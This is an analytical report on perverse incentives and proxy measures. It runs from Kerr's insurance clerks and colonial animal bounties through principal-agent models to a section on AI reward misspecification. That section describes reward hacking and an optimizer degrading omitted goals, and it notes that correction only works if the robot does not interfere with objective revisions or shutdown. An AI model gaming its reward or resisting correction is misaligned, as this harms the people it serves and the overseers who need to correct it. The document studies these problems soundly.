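# Getting what you reward and not what you intend: incentives, specifications and outcomes in designed systems

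## What it means to get what you reward and not what you intend

Designers of incentive schemes reward something they can observe in the hope of getting something they want. They often get the first without the second. A factory that pays by the piece gets more pieces and sometimes worse ones. Economists call an incentive perverse when people respond to it in ways its designers did not want and often did not foresee. The same problem occurs in hospital targets, software contracts and AI training, where researchers call it reward hacking.

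The best-known account in management is Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of his 1975 article. One of his examples is the group health claims division of a large insurance company in the eastern United States. The division wanted clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained about underpayments but mostly kept quiet about overpayments. A physician's statement often left it unclear which of two procedures the surgeon had performed, and the two carried different benefits. A clerk could write to ask, but waiting for a reply would hurt another measure the firm tracked, the share of claims paid within two days of receipt. New clerks soon learned "When in doubt, pay it out!" as an informal norm.

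The pay scheme made this worse. Each year, no more than two clerks in a section could be rated "outstanding" and receive a 5 per cent rise. Nearly everyone else received 4 per cent, and a clerk whose negligence might have meant dismissal elsewhere still received 3 per cent. Under a separate rule, anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the entire next rise. On a salary of $20,000, gross negligence cost a clerk $200, while a third late arrival cost at least $800. Kerr writes that the firm got attendance because it rewarded attendance, though it had hoped for performance.

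Even the attendance rule had a loophole, because the firm counted absences and ignored their length. Ten days away counted the same as two, so a clerk close to a third absence could prolong the second until the first was more than six months old. Sick pay eventually replaced salary, which brought the younger clerks back, but those with twenty years' service received sick pay of 90 per cent of their normal salary, tax-free.

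### From intent to outcome

This report distinguishes four things. The *intent* is what the designer wants, including whatever nobody wrote down. The insurer wanted careful people to make correct payments promptly. The *specification* is the written or coded statement of what the designer wants, such as a rule, a target, a contract requirement, a set of tests for a program, or the function that assigns rewards to an AI system in training. An *incentive* is anything that makes an action more rewarding for whoever takes it, such as money, rank, job security or a training reward. The *outcome* is what happens once people or programs respond.

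Most specifications contain a *measure*, or proxy, which is the quantity the designer observes and rewards as a stand-in for the intent. In the claims office, the measure was the complaint count. Economists call the party who wants something done the *principal*, and the party who does the work and responds to the incentive the *agent*.

Each step from intent to outcome can go wrong in its own way. When the firm turned its intent into a specification, "pay the right amount" became "draw no complaints", so half of the possible errors went unnoticed. When it turned the specification into incentives, it set pay rises as if punctuality were roughly four times as important as avoiding gross negligence, which it presumably did not believe. How the incentives affected the outcome then depended on the clerks, who knew more about their claims than any manager did.

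*Distortion* is the degree to which actions that raise the measure differ from actions that serve the intent, and economists have modelled it mathematically. *Gaming* means raising the measure by actions that do not serve the intent, whether or not they break a rule. The clerks who overpaid doubtful claims were gaming the complaint count, though they broke no rule as far as Kerr's account shows. They need not have been greedy or dishonest, since a new clerk who copied her colleagues would also have overpaid.

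### Unintended but not undesigned

Nobody at the insurer wanted overpayments, but they followed from the system's design. Anyone who looked at the complaint count, the two-day standard and the scale of rises could have predicted roughly what the clerks would do, without knowing anything about them as people. A different design would have produced a different result.

This differs from a more famous kind of unintended result. *Kinds of Order in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1964), contrasts two ways order arises among people. In an organisation, such as a firm, somebody arranges the parts according to a plan. In a spontaneous order, such as a language or the division of labour in a market, a pattern forms because many people adjust to their own circumstances, and nobody plans the whole. Hayek borrowed a description of such patterns from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher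 Adam Ferguson, who wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design" (reproduced in the Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*).

A claims office is an organisation in this sense, but its managers still could not dictate every payment. Hayek explains that an organiser wants people to use knowledge he does not have himself, so he has to govern them largely by rules and leave the detail to them. The clerk has the physician's statement in front of her and the manager does not, so the manager needs a rule or a reward. The same knowledge makes gaming possible, because the clerk can tell from it which of her errors will come to light.

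The line between the two kinds of order is not sharp. Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, allows that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on rules that somebody made on purpose, because its details would still depend on circumstances the rule-maker did not know. The clerks' norm fits that description quite well, since managers wrote the rules and a pattern that no manager had planned developed under them. The claims office differs from a language because its results can be compared with a plan. Nobody laid down English grammar to achieve something, so nobody can say that it failed, but the insurer adopted its scale of rises for a purpose and could have changed it the following year.

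In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton had asked more generally why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not expect. He listed five causes. People don't know enough to foresee every result. They make errors, for instance by repeating a habit that worked in earlier conditions. They want the immediate result so much that they neglect later ones. Their basic values may require or forbid an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change people's behaviour so that the prediction no longer comes true.

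Ignorance and error explain most of what happened at the insurer. Somebody assumed that complaints track mistakes, which is true only of underpayments. Merton wrote about "unanticipated" results, but people can anticipate a result without intending it. A manager might foresee some overpayment, dislike it, and accept it in order to pay claims within two days. Merton thought no blanket statement for or against planning was warranted, and the record of incentive schemes, some of which work well, supports this view.

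### Why people build such schemes

It is odd that the schemes are so common if the result is so easy to work out. Kerr suggests four causes, which he says only "may be pertinent".

One cause, according to Kerr, is managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, meaning simple, quantifiable standards. He grants that these can succeed in the highly predictable parts of an organisation, but thinks that elsewhere people start to pursue the standard instead of the goal. A related cause is overemphasis on highly visible behaviour. A professor's publications are easier to show than her teaching, and scoring a basket is easier to see than the pass that led to it. As a result, universities hope for good teaching but reward research, and coaches preach teamwork while individual scorers get the rewards.

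Hypocrisy differs from the other causes because the rewarder may be getting what he wants. Someone who complains about a result while benefiting from it has not made a design error. Kerr gives the example of judicial elections, in which candidates promise to be tough on crime, but in many American jurisdictions defence lawyers supply much of the campaign money and the law bars prosecutors from contributing.

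The remaining cause is an emphasis on morality or equity over efficiency. Kerr's example compares American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. Soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so they had a personal reason to obey orders that helped to win it. Soldiers in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended, whether or not the war was won, and Kerr says that a mutineer was more likely to be sent for rest than punished. Fixed tours spread the danger more fairly, but they also meant that a soldier could get home without helping the army to win. Kerr admits to some oversimplification, and the wars differed in so many other ways that the comparison cannot show how much of the disobedience came from the rule about going home. It does show that a scheme can reward the wrong thing because it was designed to be fair.

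Most of Kerr's evidence is vivid and plausible but uncontrolled. His most striking numbers come from Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging them competent. Of 598 cases begun and completed there in 1993, 570 (95 per cent) ended in a finding of incapacity. The difference in fees is hard to defend, but families may mostly bring such cases when the incapacity is already obvious. Without data from a similar county that paid a flat fee, nobody can tell how many of the 570 findings resulted from the higher fee.

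Kerr does not claim that rewards explain everything people do. Some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees will care about their work however they are rewarded. In those cases, he writes, the rewarder "is only a fortunate bystander".

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the year of Kerr's original article, the British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy. A statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control. Suppose a central bank finds a stable relation between some measure of the money supply and inflation, and begins to set policy by it. Banks and borrowers adapt to the new policy, and the relation may not survive, because it depended on their old behaviour.

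The wording most people now know as Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. Examinations were among her examples. The more everyone comes to expect a certain exam result, the less that result distinguishes between students.

Campbell's law, after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, has versions going back to 1969. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to distort the process it was supposed to monitor. People often treat this law and Goodhart's as the same, but Goodhart's emphasizes the loss of information, while Campbell's adds damage to the work itself. Both happened in the claims office. Managers could no longer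 learn much about accuracy from the complaint count, and payments became less accurate as clerks learned to keep the count down.

Both laws describe tendencies, and the "ceases" in the popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong. A measure can be rewarded for years and remain useful if the agent has no easier way to raise it than doing the work. Two stories about bounties on animals, one of them probably false, show how much depends on how easily the agent can raise the measure without serving the intent.

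### Cobras and rats

According to a story that appears to be false, the British authorities in Delhi once offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, and when the government cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001, and the story is now a stock example in writing about incentives.

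The documents give the cobra-breeding story little support. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an archival investigation by the snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, found no contemporary record of a cobra-breeding operation or of a prosecution for one. Bounties certainly existed. The Madras Presidency began paying two annas per venomous snake in 1872, and within a year it had paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it halved the rate and limited it to cobras. A newspaper report on the change mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the reward, then remarked that the region had so much scrubland that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited. When officials asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the rumour in 1887, its secretary called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". He thought the rumour probably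 arose because forest people collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward.

The group has a cause to defend, and it covers only Madras, Bombay and Bengal in detail, so its findings do not strictly rule out an episode in Delhi. Still, a story repeated for 150 years without one documented case is a poor basis for a general lesson. The rumour did affect policy. In 1877 the Bombay government declined to raise its snake rewards, arguing that higher rates would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no instance of this. Sir Joseph Fayrer, the India Office's senior medical adviser, answered in 1891 that the objection was futile because venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding them ever to pay. If he was right, officials held back a useful incentive for fear of gaming that would not have happened.

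The historian Michael Vann found records of a rat campaign in Hanoi in the French colonial archives in the 1990s and published his first article on it in 2003. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Ivan Franceschini's interview with Vann about his later book of the same name, describes the episode. In 1902 bubonic plague was spreading along the trade routes from southern China, and researchers had recently identified rat fleas as carriers. Brown rats had settled in the new sewers under Hanoi's French quarter, and residents reported rats climbing out of their toilets. The Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike. The city then offered the public a few cents for each rat tail brought to a police station.

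The numbers in the file that Vann came across, which runs from April to July 1902, looked impressive. They begin at a few hundred rats a day and soon reach the thousands, often between 7,000 and 14,000, with more than 20,000 on the highest day. After about three months the authorities discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off the tails to collect the money and letting the animals go to breed. Officials also found a network smuggling rats and other rodents into Hanoi from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

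Hanoi wanted to keep plague out. The city hoped to do that by having people kill rats, and it counted the kills by tails. Each step was a stand-in for the one before it, and people exploited more than one of them. Some cut off rats' tails and left the rats alive. Others smuggled in rats from outside the city, whose deaths did not reduce the number in Hanoi's sewers. Requiring whole carcasses would have stopped the tail-cutting but left the smuggling, and probably some of the farming, unaffected.

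Vann's account does not establish how large the fraud was, because the daily counts did not separate the tails of farmed rats from those of hunted sewer rats, and an unknown share of the hundreds of thousands must have come from real hunting. But he does provide an archival file and an official discovery, which the cobra story lacks. Rat farming also makes economic sense, unlike cobra farming, because rats breed fast and their owner could sell the tails and keep the animals for breeding.

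### Can it be wise to reward A while hoping for B?

Kerr treats the mismatch between what organisations reward and what they hope for as a defect to repair. Boettger and Greer (1994) disagree in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks inconsistent may be the sensible way to do it. They describe three conditions under which this happens.

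A police force has an official culture of crime-fighting, but much of its useful work is closer to social work, so rewarding only what fits the official goal would harm both the force and the public. In a period of great change, such as the environmental clean-up of Eastern Europe, a government could sensibly keep supporting a badly polluting factory for a while as part of a longer plan, even though it would be subsidising what it wanted to end. In a matrix organisation, where an employee answers to both a product manager and the head of a specialist department, no reward scheme will make the two sets of demands agree. Boettger and Greer accuse Kerr of wanting an organisation in which "no one needs goodness", and they would rather train people to handle inconsistent demands than ask the organisation to abolish them.

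This is partly true even of the claims office. The insurer wanted both speed and accuracy, which conflict when a physician's statement is unclear. A clerk who paid a doubtful claim within two days served one real goal but not the other, and rewriting the scheme would not have removed that conflict. Hayek also offers Boettger and Greer some indirect support. He thought that people's preference for a larger return on their efforts would not produce a beneficial order unless they also followed rules about what they ought and ought not to do.

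The defence covers only inconsistencies that somebody has reason to keep, and nothing in Kerr's account suggests that anyone at the insurer had weighed gross negligence against lateness and decided that lateness should cost four times as much. Boettger and Greer's remedy also depends on agents who know the unwritten part of the intent, care about it, and are able to act on it. A clerk who cared about accuracy could write to the physician now and then, even though this would worsen her section's two-day figure. But if the scheme penalises her for it every week, she will sooner or later stop, or the work will be left to colleagues who never wrote to physicians at all. Training in judgement works best where people are at least not punished for using it, and Kerr would probably have agreed.

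### Is the outcome the real purpose?

A more radical objection is that the outcome was not unintended. Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisations, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He saw no point in claiming that a system exists to do something it constantly fails to do. By that maxim, the purpose of the office at Kerr's insurer was to get people to their desks on time and pay doubtful claims, whatever its managers hoped or believed.

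In *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim. He pointed out that, taken literally, it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure about two-thirds of its patients, and that the purpose of the Ukrainian army is to hold Russia to a stalemate. Systems fall short because their task is hard or because somebody is working against them. They also have side effects that their operators tolerate, such as the exhaust fumes from a company's buses. If every shortfall and side effect counts as a purpose, there is no way to say that a system has failed. Alexander also objected to people using the maxim in political argument to claim that those who run an institution want its worst result.

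Beer's defenders answered that the sentence is advice about where to look, and that nobody should read it so literally. They argued that when a system has produced the same result for years, and the people in charge know about it and could change it, an observer can learn more about what keeps the system going from who gains by the result than from the mission statement. Some added that Beer was warning analysts against taking good intentions as an explanation, and was making no claim about anyone's secret motives.

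The milder reading is the useful one, and it still allows us to distinguish intent from outcome. Without a separate word for intent, "Hanoi paid for tails and got rat farms" would describe a success. The maxim adds attention to time. The rat farms were unintended when the officials in Hanoi discovered them, and the officials came to rely on other measures, such as quarantine and burning infected households' belongings, which worked better but which the population hated. Had they known about the farms and kept paying for tails for another ten years, it would have been fair to ask who was benefiting from the payments. Kerr's judges are already in that position, since they know who pays for their campaigns.

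## A simple model of why rewarding a measure distorts effort

Economists' classic model of incentives could not describe the case of Kerr's insurance clerks. In that model, an agent decides how hard to work, the principal sees the resulting output with some random error, and the two agree how much pay should depend on it. Tying pay more closely to output brings more effort, but also more risk for an agent who would prefer a steady income. "Output" stands for everything the principal cares about apart from wages, so the principal cannot reward A while hoping for B. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admitted to "continuing embarrassment" that the model could not express Kerr's title.

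A simple model of this distortion gives the agent two tasks and pays her on a measure that weights them differently than the principal does. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, traces the standard version to the accounting researchers Feltham and Xie (1994). Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a model of this kind to describe any performance measure by two properties, its distortion and its risk.

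### Two tasks and one bonus

Call the agent's effort on the two tasks a₁ and a₂. The value to the principal is

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

where f₁ is the worth of one unit of effort on the first task, and f₂ the worth of one unit on the second. The principal cannot write a contract on V, perhaps because it includes things like customers' goodwill that no court could verify. He can write one on the measure

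P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The pair f = (f₁, f₂) represents the intent, and g = (g₁, g₂) represents what the measure picks up. Effort costs the agent (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. Her pay is s + bP, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate, which represents the strength of the incentive.

The agent chooses her effort to maximise pay minus cost. Increasing a₁ raises her pay at the rate bg₁ and her cost at the rate a₁, so she stops at a₁ = bg₁. By the same reasoning a₂ = bg₂, so her choice does not depend on the principal's values, f.

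The surplus that principal and agent share is V minus the cost of effort. Wages drop out, because they only move money from one to the other. Putting in the agent's choices gives

surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

where f·g means f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² means g₁² + g₂². Value rises in proportion to b, while the cost of effort rises with its square. The surplus is greatest at

best b = (f·g)/|g|²

and it then equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the principal could simply dictate effort, he would choose a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, for an ideal surplus of |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the ideal that the best bonus can reach, which is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows from the same point. Arrows in the same direction give the whole ideal surplus. At 45 degrees the best bonus reaches half of it, and at a right angle nothing.

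The length of g does not affect this share. If a firm records sales in pence instead of pounds, g becomes a hundred times longer, the best b becomes a hundred times smaller, and the agent does what she did before. Gibbons distinguishes scale, which is the length of g, from alignment, which depends on its direction. The principal can correct for scale by choosing b, but no choice of b changes alignment.

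The table gives the surplus for three measures. In every case the ideal is 1.

| Bonus rate b | Measure counts both useful tasks: f = (1, 1), g = (1, 1) | Measure leaves out a useful task: f = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) | Measure counts a harmful task: f = (1, −1), g = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.5 | −9 |

In the middle column, the agent at b = 1 puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second, producing a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5. At b = 2, value and cost are both 2. At b = 3, she produces a value of 3 with effort that costs her 4.5, and if the principal has to pay her enough to keep her in the job, he bears the loss of 1.5.

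An excessive bonus also reduces the surplus in the left-hand column, where the measure is perfect, because the agent works past the point where the extra output justifies the extra effort. The losses at b = 3 therefore come mostly from the size of the bonus. Distortion itself halves the highest surplus that any bonus rate can achieve in the middle column.

The right-hand column resembles the Hanoi rat bounty, with hunting sewer rats as the first task and farming rats as the second. The bonus makes people do equal amounts of each, so the benefit and the harm cancel out, the effort is wasted, and it is best to offer no bonus. The model treats both tasks as equally hard, so the outcome in Hanoi may have been worse if farmed tails were easier to get than hunted ones.

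An activity that is merely useless, such as rewording reports so that they score better, is less damaging. With f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the best bonus is 0.5 and the surplus is half the ideal. In this model, a measure that counts a worthless task as fully as a useful one loses the same share of the ideal surplus as a measure that ignores one of two equally useful tasks.

### Noise is a different problem

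Real measures also move with luck, such as the weather, a recession or a run of difficult customers. Add a random term with variance σ² to P, and let r stand for how strongly the agent dislikes risk. A bonus now makes her income uncertain, and she needs extra pay worth rb²σ²/2 to put up with it. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the surplus under the best bonus splits into three factors:

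surplus = ideal surplus × cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²)

Suppose a measure weights both tasks correctly, with f = g = (1, 1), but is so noisy that rσ² = 2. The best bonus falls from 1 to 0.5, the agent puts half a unit of effort into each task, and the surplus is 0.5, the same as the most that the distorted but noise-free measure in the middle column could produce. Averaging the noisy measure over a longer period would help, because the agent divides her effort correctly but does too little. More data on the distorted measure would change nothing, since she would still put a full unit into one task and none into the other.

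A principal needs to know whether paying for a measure will produce valuable actions, and a high correlation in past data between the measure and what the principal wants does not show this. People often judge measures by that correlation, which Gibbons, following an earlier paper by Baker, calls a confusion. For example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager whose bonus depends on earnings will neglect the long run.

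If risk were the main limit on incentives, pay should depend less on results in more uncertain environments. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) notes that empirical research had given this prediction little support. This is a good reason not to treat risk as the only limit, though it does not prove that distortion is the main one.

Separating noise from distortion also depends on an assumption about costs. Schnedler proved that, among equally noisy measures, the perfectly aligned one is always best only if all tasks are equally difficult and effort on one never makes another easier or harder. In Budde's counterexample, only the first of two tasks has any value, but work on either makes the other easier. One measure counts only the first task, while another counts both equally and has twice the variance, so the two have the same ratio of signal to noise. If the agent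 dislikes risk enough, the principal does better with the distorted measure. Because the tasks support each other, a bonus on both produces more measured effort for the same amount of risk, and this gain outweighs the loss from misdirected effort. Without noise or risk aversion, the aligned measure is best again.

### When tasks compete for attention

In the two-task model, a bonus on one task never reduces effort on the other, because working on one task doesn't make the other harder and the agent would do nothing without a bonus. These assumptions don't fit teachers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order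 to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

Holmstrom and Milgrom change two assumptions. Attention is limited, so more effort on one task makes effort on another more costly. And people do some work without any bonus, because they may enjoy working up to a point. Suppose a school can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and leave noise aside. The best bonus on basic skills is then

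bonus = B₁ − kB₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. k is how much effort on thinking falls when effort on basic skills rises by one unit (C₁₂/C₂₂, in terms of the cost function C). If drilling displaces nothing, k is zero and the bonus should equal the full value of the drilling. If every extra hour of drilling takes half an hour from discussion, and an hour of each is worth the same, the bonus should be half that value. If the displaced discussion is worth more than the drilling, the formula gives a negative bonus. If good drilling makes discussion easier, k is negative and the school should pay more than the drilling is worth in itself.

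In an extreme case, the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the job is worthless without some of that unmeasured care, and the builder doesn't mind how he divides his time between the parts of the work. On a fixed fee, he works as long as he would willingly work without a bonus and divides the time as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his effort into punctuality, which makes the job worthless. The fixed fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk, so the argument doesn't depend on insuring him against it.

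Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why commercial building contracts often reward timely completion but home remodelling contracts seldom do, even though remodelling delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality separately. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any deadline.

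The same reasoning may explain why firms give employees weaker incentives than independent contractors. An employee uses equipment, a brand or customer relationships that belong to the firm, and changes in the value of these assets are hard to measure. A strong bonus on current output would tempt her to run them down. A contractor who owns the assets bears that loss herself, so the firm can safely offer her strong incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive pay. The comparison fits the theory but does not test it, because people who buy a franchise may differ from those who take a salaried job.

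When designing jobs, employers can put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, then use strong incentives only in the first. They can also restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the work they want. This is why a salesperson on commission may be freer to run personal errands during office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage.

All of this assumes that agents do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage and follow instructions when they have no reason not to. But in the two-task model a flat wage produces no effort, so paying a small bonus on even a badly distorted measure is worthwhile as long as f·g is positive. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the job. In windscreen fitting, output rose after a firm introduced piece rates. Gibbons treats this as an exception to Kerr's rule because the work is narrow and easy to monitor.

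### Leaving things out of a machine's objective

The designer of an AI system writes a reward function, as an employer writes a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that both leave things out for much the same reasons. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine how much harm these omissions can do.

In this model, the world has L attributes, and a human wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the L attributes. The robot loses nothing by making more effort, so it keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as possible.

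Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

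Suppose the initial ranking scores 1 on revenue, 1 on engagement quality and 7 on each of the other two measures, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. The objective can still increase, so the system continues. If no score can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 on revenue, 7.1 on engagement and zero on the other two. The total is then about 14, lower than the initial 16.

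That loss is modest because the floor is at zero. For a larger loss, take two attributes x and y whose sum cannot exceed zero, and let the human's utility be −e^(−x) − e^(−y). Each extra unit of either attribute adds less utility than the last, and each further unit lost removes more. Utility is −2 at x = y = 0, but a robot told to maximise x will push y down to its floor. Utility then ends at about −3 if the floor is −1, about −148 if it is −5, and about −22,000 if it is −10. If utility were simply x + y, the same robot would do no harm, because each unit of x it gained would be worth as much as the unit of y it gave up.

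Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem distinguishes these two cases by the set of feasible states of the world that have at least a given level of utility. The set is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If it is compact for every level of utility, then any incomplete objective that is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions can push the human's utility below any given level, provided the floor on some omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some level, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

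The proof of the harmful direction is short. Compactness guarantees that, among the states that are good enough for the human, one scores highest on the robot's objective. From that state, reducing an omitted attribute a little frees resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, which increases the score. So some feasible state scores higher than every acceptable state, and a robot that optimises fully ends up in an unacceptable one.

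"Arbitrarily costly" therefore has a limited meaning, because in any particular world with fixed floors the loss is finite and may be small. Compactness is guaranteed if utility and resource use each add up attribute by attribute, resource use never becomes negligible, and each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as the human gets more of it. Diminishing returns are common enough to make the last condition plausible for many things people want, but whether an omitted attribute can fall far enough to cause a disaster depends on the case.

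Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In one, the robot must not change any attribute missing from its objective, so any gain on the objective is a real gain for the human. But it is hard to build a robot that avoids affecting a long list of things nobody has told it about.

The other remedy is for the human to revise the objective at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. This does not help if the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain elsewhere, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the robot wastes nothing, and gives up an omitted attribute only to improve a mentioned one. The human can then name the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, let the robot improve them for a while, and revise the list. In the recommender example, revenue and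 engagement would be the right objective only until all the scores had reached 5. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the human to react, and must not interfere with the revisions.

Each remedy alone guarantees some improvement but not the best outcome. Combining them reaches the optimum if, at every step, the human names only the most and the least important attributes and the robot holds all the others fixed. To do this, the human must see the whole state of the world and know how much each attribute matters at that moment. The designers in the example left out community well-being because it was hard to measure, and revising the objective every week would not make it easier to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences, limits on human rationality and disagreement between people to future work.

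### Which assumptions do the work

The economic models restrict pay to a linear formula, s + bP, for convenience. In a model with one task and one decision, a large payment for reaching a threshold can do better. But if the agent works over a whole year and can see her results as they accumulate, she has no reason to continue once she has passed the threshold. Linear pay gives her the same incentive every day. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2012) offers a justification for linear pay that fits gaming well. It shows that, under very general conditions, a linear contract is best if the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent and judges each contract by its worst possible outcome.

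The size of the possible loss depends more on how hard the agent optimizes and what limits it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimizes without limit and can keep reducing the attributes omitted from its objective. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to model an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among many qualities, only some of which its designers evaluate. Even though this agent acts partly on the designers' real aims, it puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities, and the result is worse than the ideal. But the proof shows only that some loss occurs, and an agent that only neglects a quality cannot reduce it indefinitely.

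Wang and Huang add that designers can often inspect a reward model, a trained model that scores another model's outputs, far more closely than an employer can inspect a human incentive scheme. They propose calculating in advance how the weight the reward model gives each quality compares with the weight the designers want it to have. The accuracy of this calculation is limited by the estimates of the designers' own weights, which Wang and Huang would get from experts or user studies.

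In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) let the objective refer to anything instead of assuming that it omits whole attributes, but the designer can convey only limited information about his preferences. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will produce a catastrophe, although a random or very simple agent would be harmless. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results, much as a moderate bonus gets some good out of a distorted measure. The right limit is harder to find than the best b in the two-task model, because the principal there can calculate b only by knowing f, whereas this designer cannot state his preferences in full.

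## Pay by results for windscreen fitters and for software salespeople

The windscreen fitters whom Gibbons treated as an exception to Kerr's rule worked for Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. Until January 1994 Safelite paid them by the hour. Over the next year and a half, new managers moved them in stages to a piece rate, a set payment for each piece of glass they fitted. Output rose sharply and labour became cheaper. Software vendors also pay their salespeople by results, but at one large vendor the scheme led salespeople to cut prices for their own benefit. The price cuts cost the vendor about as much as the commissions did.

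### Piece rates at Safelite

Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 Safelite fitters over 19 months, most of them under both hourly pay and piece rates. He could do so because the firm's computer system, introduced mainly to control stock and shorten delays, already recorded each fitter's work. The piece rate averaged about $20 per unit. If a fitter's piece-rate earnings for the week came to less than about $11 an hour, the firm paid the hourly amount instead, which happened often.

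A firm that pays by the hour can dismiss people who fall below a minimum output, but it has to choose one minimum for everyone. In Lazear's model, the best compromise is too demanding for the slowest workers and too easy for the fastest, who gain nothing by exceeding it. A piece rate with a guaranteed wage changes little for the slowest and pays the fastest for doing more. Average output should therefore rise, output should vary more between workers, and the job should attract faster workers.

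At Safelite, the average fitter installed 2.69 units of glass in an eight-hour day on hourly pay and 3.23 on piece rates, a fifth more. But demand for car glass depends on storms and on how much people drive, and the firm had changed in other ways under its new managers. Once Lazear allowed for the month and the year, the difference was 36 per cent. When he also compared each fitter only with the same fitter's output at other times, it was 20 per cent. So slightly more than half of the gain came from the same people installing more glass. Much of the rest came from changes in who worked there, though the order in which Safelite moved people to the new plan may explain some of it.

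The 2000 version of the study puts the total gain at 44 per cent. Most of the difference from the 1996 figure seems to come from the conversion to percentages. The 1996 paper reports an estimated change of 0.36 in the logarithm of output as a gain of 36 per cent, but it corresponds to a rise of about 43 per cent. Converted correctly, the gain for an individual fitter is 22 per cent.

Piece rates made some fitters leave. The share who left each month rose by about 0.7 percentage points, a fifth of the usual rate, with increases among all but the most productive. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 per cent because the fitters who took the most had left and Safelite had replaced them with people who took less. Individual fitters took about as much as before.

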